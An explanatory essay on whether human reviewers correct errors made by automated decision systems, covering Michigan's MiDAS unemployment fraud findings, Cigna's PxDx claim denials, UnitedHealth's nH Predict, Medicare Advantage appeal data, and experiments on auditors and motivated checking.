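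Private lawsuits over meal deductions can be harder to bring as a group. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported on an April 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Missouri in a lawsuit against MHM Health Professionals. The judge allowed a group claim over how the company had estimated wages during a Kronos outage, because one policy had applied to everyone, but refused to allow one over meal deductions, because employees' experiences varied widely between facilities and jobs. Nurses and technicians at Saint Luke's had a similar problem a few months earlier. A missed lunch is worth too little for most people to sue alone, so these rulings may end many claims without anyone deciding whether the deductions were accurate.

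Employers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording when breaks start and end. Smith (2018), in *3 Steps to Minimize Risks with Auto-Deducted Meal Breaks*, advises employers that it is safest to have hourly workers clock in and out for meals. Workers will sometimes forget, and a nurse who clocks out may still answer a patient's call. But if a nurse never clocks out for lunch, payroll staff can see the gap in the record and ask about it.

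## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency published figures that allow an imperfect comparison between decisions that a person checked and decisions that nobody checked. None of the payroll lawsuits included such a comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to accuse people of lying to get benefits. The program decided most cases alone and passed the rest to an investigator. The agency later reviewed almost 63,000 of these fraud findings and reversed about 70 percent of them.

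### How a mismatch became fraud

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional misstatement. In *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 decision in a suit by five claimants, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS checked for fraud.

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS compared the two. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks, a method called income spreading.

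Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and collects benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the pay comes to $500 a week, so the carpenter seems to have worked during all eight weeks on benefits, even though everything the carpenter told the agency was true.

MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and listed possible reasons they had believed they were owed the benefits. Anyone who picked "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even if they had denied any intent to mislead. Claimants also got a fraud finding if they didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper.

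Many people never saw the questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. MiDAS searched six years back, so some of them had stopped using the account long before the email arrived. It also kept mailing letters to addresses from which the post office had already returned mail as undeliverable. Federal reviewers found that most of the fraud findings they examined were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

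Some claimants were partly to blame. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the suit, said she didn't know about her questionnaire, but someone had checked her account 22 times before the agency found fraud, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. Still, a claimant's failure to respond isn't evidence that they lied about a job.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal a finding. After that, MiDAS billed them, and the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

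### What the state gained

The penalty was four times the overpayment if that came to $500 or more, plus interest of one percent a month. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which looks like the work of income spreading. MiDAS charged her $4,706 for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824. (Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so bad evidence doesn't always mean an innocent claimant.)

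The penalties went into a state fund whose growth became part of the scandal. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented accused claimants, writes of growth from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch (Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*). The fund's accounts appear in a brief by an analyst at the legislature's fiscal agency, Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*:

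| Fiscal year ending | Revenue, millions | Balance at year's end, millions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | $16.7 | $3.1 |
| September 2013, just before MiDAS | $26.7 | $35.1 |
| September 2014 | $29.4 | $63.5 |
| September 2015 | $47.7 | $110.0 |
| September 2016 | $61.0 | $159.5 |

The $3 million starting point is misleading because it dates from two years before MiDAS, after a year of unusually heavy spending. The balance had recovered to $35 million when MiDAS launched. It grew by $124 million over the next three years, but much of that growth would have happened anyway, because the fund was already taking in $26.7 million a year and the state was spending little of it.

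Revenue is a better guide. Over those three years the fund took in about $58 million more than it would have at the 2013 rate. Not all of that increase came from false accusations, since revenue was already rising and the fund also collects penalties from employers. Gielczyk calls the share that came from wrongly accused people "unknown." Still, the state benefited from the money, spending it on job training and moving $10 million into its general budget.

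### Does an investigator halve the error rate?

In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced the results of its review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

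A better-known figure, 93 percent, comes from an earlier batch of cases decided by computer. The agency had reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Kohl and others overstate the total by applying that rate to all the findings.

The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so we can't conclude that the investigators cut the error rate in half. Unanswered questionnaires were probably more common among the cases that the computer decided alone, and Lawson notes that the agency's examiners overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. Those cases may therefore have included more findings that were certain to be overturned, whatever the claimant had done.

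Both rates also leave out the people whom investigators cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. Suppose the computer refers 100 accusations to investigators who never clear a guilty person. Two very different groups of investigators could produce the same 44 percent:

| | Referrals as bad as the computer's own findings | Referrals sounder from the start |
|---|---|---|
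| False accusations referred | 85 | 44 |
| True accusations referred | 15 | 56 |
| False accusations dropped | 73 | 0 |
| False accusations upheld | 12 | 44 |
| Share of fraud findings that are false | 44% | 44% |

The August figures are consistent with either column, even though investigators caught 86 percent of the false accusations in the first and none in the second.

The agency also left out 4,955 cases that people had settled through appeals, about 7 percent of the total. This omission matters less, because the two rates would still be about 30 percentage points apart even if the outcomes of all those cases had narrowed the gap as much as possible.

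A bigger worry is that the agency was reviewing its own fraud findings. It had a reason to uphold them, since reversals meant refunds, which came to more than $20.8 million. By 2017 it also faced pressure to reverse them, from lawsuits and a member of Congress. Judges outside the agency had affirmed fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which cites a state audit. But people with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate doesn't show how many of the unappealed findings would have been upheld.

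It is not always clear which findings involved an investigator. By the August figures, the computer made 64 percent of the findings, but the agency had once estimated that only 14.8 percent were potentially "auto-adjudicated" as claimants' lawyers used the term. In one plaintiff's case, an employee typed old answers into MiDAS. About four hours later, the case went from pending to closed as part of an automated batch, though a different employee swore to having decided it.

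A claimant could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. They would have owed the overpayment but no penalty. With a penalty of four times the overpayment, four fifths of the original bill was wrong, before interest.

### Investigators who used the same rule

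The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report from May 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gives reasons for the reversals, which the final totals do not. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter.

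That is about 4,950 cases, or a third of the staff-involved findings the agency had reviewed. Without them, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent.

An investigator who gets the carpenter's file can divide $6,500 by 13, get $500 a week, and agree with the computer. The arithmetic is right, but the carpenter didn't earn the money evenly over the 13 weeks. Unlike a doctor who signs off on an insurer's denials in seconds, this investigator could spend an hour on the file and still miss the mistake. To find it, the investigator would have to ask the employer which weeks the carpenter worked.

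MiDAS reached its findings through "logic trees," chains of if-then rules, and Lawson writes that staff members could decide cases "based on the same logic trees." Even a careful, honest reviewer who applies the system's faulty rule will reproduce its errors.

Michelle Davison's case shows how this could happen with two people involved. In October 2014 the agency mailed a questionnaire to an address in Flint where Davison probably no longer lived. Another letter to that address came back undeliverable in November. In December Davison called the agency and gave a new address, a homeless shelter, but the agency didn't resend the questionnaire. In January it found fraud. An examiner swore to having decided the case on the information available at the time, and said a manager had approved the decision. The returned letter and the new address were reasons to doubt that Davison had seen the questions.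 She eventually appealed and won.

The 72 percent figure also has limits. The number of staff-involved cases was about 28,000 in the May report but 22,589 in the final count, so the agency must have reclassified some. The agency also reversed wage-averaging cases automatically unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't, so some of those claimants may really have worked while collecting benefits. The investigators were following their agency's accepted practice, since the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging only later.

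Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached a claimant and learned something new. In these cases, a phone call at the start might have prevented a false finding.

Before MiDAS, the agency's staff seem to have leaned in favor of claimants, so greed doesn't explain the investigators' errors very well. CSG, a contractor on the project, recommended automation to change a culture in which employees were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they considered it too punitive. The state wanted more fraud findings than its own reviewers were making, and it got them by changing the procedure. Experiments can better answer whether a reviewer's own incentives also matter.

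### Who exposed the errors

Some of the first objections came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud, advice that "went unheeded." Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in 2014, said she turned off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015 because employees had told her that the system found fraud too often. Both accounts are in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

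So people who worked for the operator did notice, but it took nearly two years for anyone to act. By then claimants had sued, in *Zynda v. Arwood* (April 2015), and in July state auditors had criticized the agency's handling of returned mail. It's hard to say whether the employees' warnings would have been enough without this outside pressure, especially since Moffet-Massey kept defending the practice. When a federal official wrote in September that an automated system may not decide fraud, she replied that the regulations contained no such limit. In November the US Department of Labor formally found that Michigan had violated federal law.

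Appeals judges had been rejecting the fraud findings for some time, but case by case. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The agency's first review covered only cases that the computer had decided alone. After that review produced the 93 percent figure, Michigan congressman Sander Levin demanded a review of the remaining cases. In January 2017, the agency agreed to add the cases in which its staff had taken part (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The expanded review showed how often the investigators' findings were wrong.

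### After people took over

Since August 2015, trained staff have had to decide every fraud case. A settlement of the *Zynda* suit in February 2017 made that binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It also required wage records showing which week the pay was for, required fraud notices by mail as well as email, and barred collection while an appeal is pending. The settlement therefore changed the rules for finding fraud as well as who applied them, and the weekly wage records may have helped more than the human review. While the suit was pending, one of the claimants' lawyers complained to Metro Times that the agency was keeping many of the old standards and just "administering that through individuals."

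Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman, whom the agency had billed $19,910, filed a separate suit in September 2015. Three weeks later, after finally reviewing the information he had sent, the agency canceled its finding and returned the money it had taken. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the settlement covered only about 3,000 people because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone whose money the state first took more than six months before the suit.

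Fraud penalties nearly disappeared for a while. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency imposed $36,756 in all of 2018, according to its reply to state auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). Cahoo's penalty alone had been three quarters of that amount. Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to one times, but even at the old rate the total would have been under $150,000. Investigators may have been clearing innocent people, or they may have become too cautious to accuse anyone. The total rose to $12.5 million in only part of 2023.

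The agency was replying to auditors who had found errors in the opposite direction. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that over a recent 20-month period, the agency had set penalties too low at least half the time and may have missed $840 million. Of the 25 cases sampled, 21 had a wrong penalty or none. The auditors blamed faulty programming in MiDAS, and the agency agreed that the software couldn't impose the required penalties under several federal pandemic programs.

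These errors hurt the state, and its staff still didn't correct them. That is some evidence that reviewers miss a program's mistakes because they depend on the program, whichever side the mistakes favor. The pandemic weakens this evidence, because weekly claims had peaked at 77 times their usual level and the agency moved its entire investigations division to other work in March 2020.

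## Health insurers: doctors who sign off on automated denials

In Michigan, a computer could make a finding of fraud without human review. Many states, however, require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor works for the insurer, which saves money when it denies a claim.

### PxDx: fifty claims in ten seconds

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary." Cheryl Dopke, a doctor who worked for Cigna, signed the denial letter. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica found internal records showing that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

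Cigna had processed the claim with PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares the codes on a claim with the list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

The software can't take account of a symptom that is in the patient's file but not on the claim. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the file either and signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

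Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months. Three doctors made at least 264,000 of the denials. At this pace, few doctors can have pulled a claim out of the batch and opened the file, though they may have been free to do so. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

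The quick review made these denials profitable. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which takes a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had been paying many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it did so after estimating that it would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than $135.

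Before PxDx, some of Cigna's errors favored patients, because it paid for tests they didn't need. PxDx removed many of those errors, but patients had to find any new ones that favored Cigna. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would appeal. Many patients, like workers who don't file exception reports, would rather lose a small sum than argue over it.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. This doctor had evidently looked at the records, so a lack of information doesn't explain the decision. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

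A review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but weaker evidence that the denial was wrong. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the design of PxDx, argued that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If a plan never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, a longer review may not change the decision. ProPublica didn't report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

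Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review." No court has ruled on whether that is true. Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that PxDx hadn't denied the claims of two plaintiffs, including the first named, Suzanne Kisting-Leung. Judge Dale Drozd accepted a version of this argument for three plaintiffs after reading a sworn statement from a Cigna doctor, according to InsuranceNewsNet's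 *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients may have to guess which process rejected their claim, but Cigna has the records that show it.

The March 2025 ruling also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits under the federal employee benefits law, but let part of the case continue. In its answer to the remaining claims, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." The case was still pending in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

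### nH Predict: a forecast that helps set the review date

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. After a hospital stay, they cover care in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. UnitedHealth's plans use a subsidiary, naviHealth, to decide whether to cover this care and when to stop.

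nH Predict, naviHealth's software, compares a patient with similar past patients. It forecasts how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain, and how much therapy and help at home they will need. UnitedHealth explains how its staff use the forecast in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief that includes sworn statements from company managers.

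About 1,500 nurses and therapists work as care coordinators, following patients during their stays. They use the forecast to plan discharge and help set the date of the next coverage review. At that review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only a physician can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says these physicians examine each patient's clinical information, apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict.

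If it works as described, this procedure is a much better check than PxDx. It favors the patient because one clinician can approve care, while a denial requires a referral and then a physician's decision.

But a forecast can affect coverage even if no physician looks at it, because it can influence when coverage is reviewed. Suppose two patients each need 25 days of care, and nH Predict forecasts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. The patient with the shorter forecast might have reviews on days 14 and 20, while the other has one review on day 24. If each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage, the first patient's risk is 19 percent and the second's is 10 percent. Coordinators can change the review dates, and UnitedHealth says they use their own clinical judgment, so the size of this effect depends on how often they depart from the forecast.

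Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, stated that from 2019 until May 2023 staff also ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a physician. UnitedHealth says in its brief that the physicians never relied on nH Predict to deny these requests. Druga doesn't explain why staff ran the report at that point.

Patients and patients' estates sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict model in place of doctors. They also allege that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate," according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). No court has found that the model has this error rate.

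In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will consider whether they did. It could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether the patients should have had more days of care.

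*Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) dealt only with what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgment, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the software, and how naviHealth evaluates and pays its staff, but it doesn't have to produce the source code.

The documents on pay could be important. UnitedHealth had offered to show that physicians' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It objected to producing performance measures for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators can't deny care. But coordinators choose which cases go to a physician, and they would have a reason to refer more cases if naviHealth judged them on how short their patients' stays were.

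UnitedHealth Group denies wrongdoing in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and notes that the court hasn't certified a class. That month the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

### Counting mistaken approvals

Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process.

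The Minnesota court's order cites the report as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The Senate staff left open whether software or people caused the increase. The timing suggests that software may have contributed, especially for skilled nursing facilities, where the denial rate in 2022 was nine times the 2019 rate.

The documents give more detail on which errors the insurers looked for. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials. In its minutes, a committee attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review." In other words, the company believed the model identified requests that its reviewers should have refused, and it may have been right.

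CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests. CVS measured the rate of what it called "Mistake" approvals, which was ten times higher for post-acute care than for hospital admissions. The subcommittee's summary mentions no similar rate for mistaken denials. If CVS didn't measure one, its correction was asymmetric at the design stage, before any doctor saw a case.

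In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw weak denials early, or to identify weak denials that patients would not contest.

### Why a 95 percent reversal rate corrects few errors

The newest official figures are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The office examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which cover about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent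 of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

For every 10,000 requests, then, insurers denied 1,200. Patients appealed 216 of the denials and won about 205. Nobody appealed the other 984, so appeals reversed only 17 percent of all denials.

The number of remaining errors depends on how many of those 984 denials were wrong. The table counts every reversal as a corrected error and the 11 denials upheld on appeal as correct.

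| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrong denials | Share of all denials | Share of errors that appeals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 205 | 17% | 100% |
| 13% | 333 | 28% | 62% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% | 29% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% | 18% |

Every row fits the published figures. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which makes the upper rows more likely. But patients who have just left a hospital may be too ill to appeal, even with a strong case. If the plaintiffs' "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from successful appeals, it doesn't establish the error rate among all denials either.

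A better way to estimate errors is to have independent experts examine a sample of all denials. The inspector general did this for an earlier report, which found that 13 percent of advance approval denials and 18 percent of payment denials were wrong, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022). That study covered many kinds of care, so its rate may not apply to nursing facilities. In 2024 insurers reversed 17 percent of nursing facility denials through appeals alone, which is more than 13 percent. Either those denials were wrong more often than average, or insurers reversed some for reasons other than error, such as new paperwork or the cost of contesting the appeal.

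naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14 percent of them, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. It would be a mistake to treat these figures as nH Predict's error rate. By Druga's account, naviHealth had stopped using the software for admission requests a year earlier, so they describe denials that physicians made without it.

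The reversals show that people who work for insurers can recognize a bad denial, or at least one they don't want to defend. They reversed the denials after someone objected, when they probably had more information than the original physician did.

Appeals succeed much less often for other kinds of post-acute care. The health policy group KFF reports higher denial rates for the two most expensive kinds, and the hospital association AHA reports the share of denials reversed on appeal. Becker's reports naviHealth's own denial rates.

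| Facility | Denied, all 19 insurers | Denied by naviHealth | Reversed if appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 73% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 68% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 14% | 95% |

naviHealth denied the most requests for the two kinds of facility where, according to UnitedHealth's sworn statements, it doesn't use nH Predict at all. Whatever explains those rates, it isn't that forecast.

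Insurers may reverse fewer of these denials because the denials were better justified, or because more money is at stake. Some insurers reversed 14 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials, and others as many as 86 percent. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a wide range, so the reversal rate probably also reflects how readily each insurer gives in.

Insurers' groups responded to the inspector general's findings in MedCity News (2026). Better Medicare Alliance said the 2024 data were outdated because insurers had since eliminated about 6.5 million advance approvals, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. AHIP, the industry's main trade group, said the reports ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. These points are relevant to how much insurers should review, but they don't show that the denials were right.

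### What the laws require besides a signature

When ProPublica described PxDx to regulators, several rules already seemed to forbid reviews that were only a formality. California required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Maryland's insurance regulator said doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's results would have trouble complying with state law. But a former Cigna executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea.

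California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so signing batches of denials without opening the files would be hard to defend.

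SB 1120 therefore regulates the reviewer's information as well as the sign-off. But it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't address how an insurer pays or ranks its reviewers. The federal law that ended most of the claims against UnitedHealth would probably also keep SB 1120 from applying to Medicare Advantage.

Medicare has similar rules. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base these decisions on the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendations, and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also told insurers that year that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. CMS proposed further limits on AI but left them out of the rule it issued in April 2025.

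Under rules that took effect in 2026, insurers must give a specific reason for each denial, decide ordinary requests within seven days and publish their denial and appeal rates. Specific reasons should help patients decide whether to appeal. But the published rates combine all kinds of care, which would hide the difference between 12 percent for nursing facilities and 65 percent for long-term care hospitals. The deadline also doesn't guarantee reviewers a minimum amount of time for each decision.

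The Senate staff wanted CMS to go further and make sure that software doesn't have "undue influence on human reviewers." They warned that reviewers might feel pressure to go along with the software even if it could only approve requests.

None of these rules requires an insurer to separate its reviewers' pay or ratings from the money it saves. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot that CMS scheduled to begin in six states in January 2026, contractors use AI to screen requests for certain services in traditional Medicare. A clinician has to make any denial, but the contractor earns a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for quality.

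## Experiments: do people check less when an error suits them or their employer?

A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials worked for the company that saved money on them, spent about a second on each claim and, according to former employees, didn't open the patient's file. Any of these could explain a missed error, and court records can't separate their effects. Experiments can, at least in part, because researchers randomly assign people to different conditions.

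### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative experiment was about pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a client.

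Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. Auditors and plants told them beforehand that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. Auditors could lose certification for filing inaccurate reports, but the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

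The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, picked at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
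- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The published estimates imply roughly these results:

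| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance.

Part of the gap under the old system might have an innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, whereas the colleges came unannounced. But advance notice can't explain why the gap shrank, because plants in both groups knew their audit dates. It also doesn't explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

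Auditors also reported fewer very low pollution readings than the colleges found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. So some invented readings made a plant look dirtier than it was, but they still kept the client out of trouble because they were under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The difference therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

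The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, seem to have made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

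### Which change did the work?

All the plants in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. This matters for anyone who wants to copy it, because an employer could easily let an outsider recheck a sample of its timecards but would be more reluctant to let an outsider choose and pay its payroll staff.

Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, as the plants got cleaner, and then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The jump suggests that the pay made auditors more truthful, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time, so something else that changed for them that season could be responsible.

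The other evidence comes from the old system, in which plants chose and paid their audit firms. After the colleges started checking under that system, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, rechecking helps even when the reviewer still depends on the client.

The higher fee probably wasn't enough by itself, because an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. If plants could still pick their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business.

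The Gujarat results don't directly show that a payroll supervisor would look harder under different incentives, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, while a supervisor who approves a time card with a missing lunch may not realize anything is wrong. Laboratory studies are more relevant to whether incentives change how hard people look for errors.

### Looking longer at bad news

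In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to judge a student by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information. People who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, according to a summary quoted by Decision Science News.

In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that the strip would stay the same color if they were healthy, and others that it would stay the same color if they had the deficiency. The strip never changed color. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

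In these experiments, people stopped checking sooner when they liked the answer. That alone can produce asymmetric correction, even if nobody lies or misreads anything. Suppose a supervisor has a 30 percent chance of spotting an error each time they look at a timecard, and each look is independent. One look catches 30 percent of errors, while three looks catch 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). A supervisor who looks once at cards that keep labor costs down and three times at cards that push them up would catch errors that hurt the employer at more than twice the rate of errors that help it.

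Checking unwelcome results more closely can also be sensible, because they are sometimes surprising too. Someone who has always felt healthy has good reason to doubt a test strip that shows a serious deficiency. Likewise, a supervisor may recheck a time card that shows eleven hours, even without caring about the budget, because most cards show eight.

Later research is mixed. *Who is at risk of bias?* reports two studies in which people rated scientific findings as less trustworthy and credible when the findings clashed with their own attitudes. Traits such as general mistrust and discomfort with ambiguity didn't predict who would do this. The effect is related, but it concerns how people rate evidence, not how long they keep checking it.

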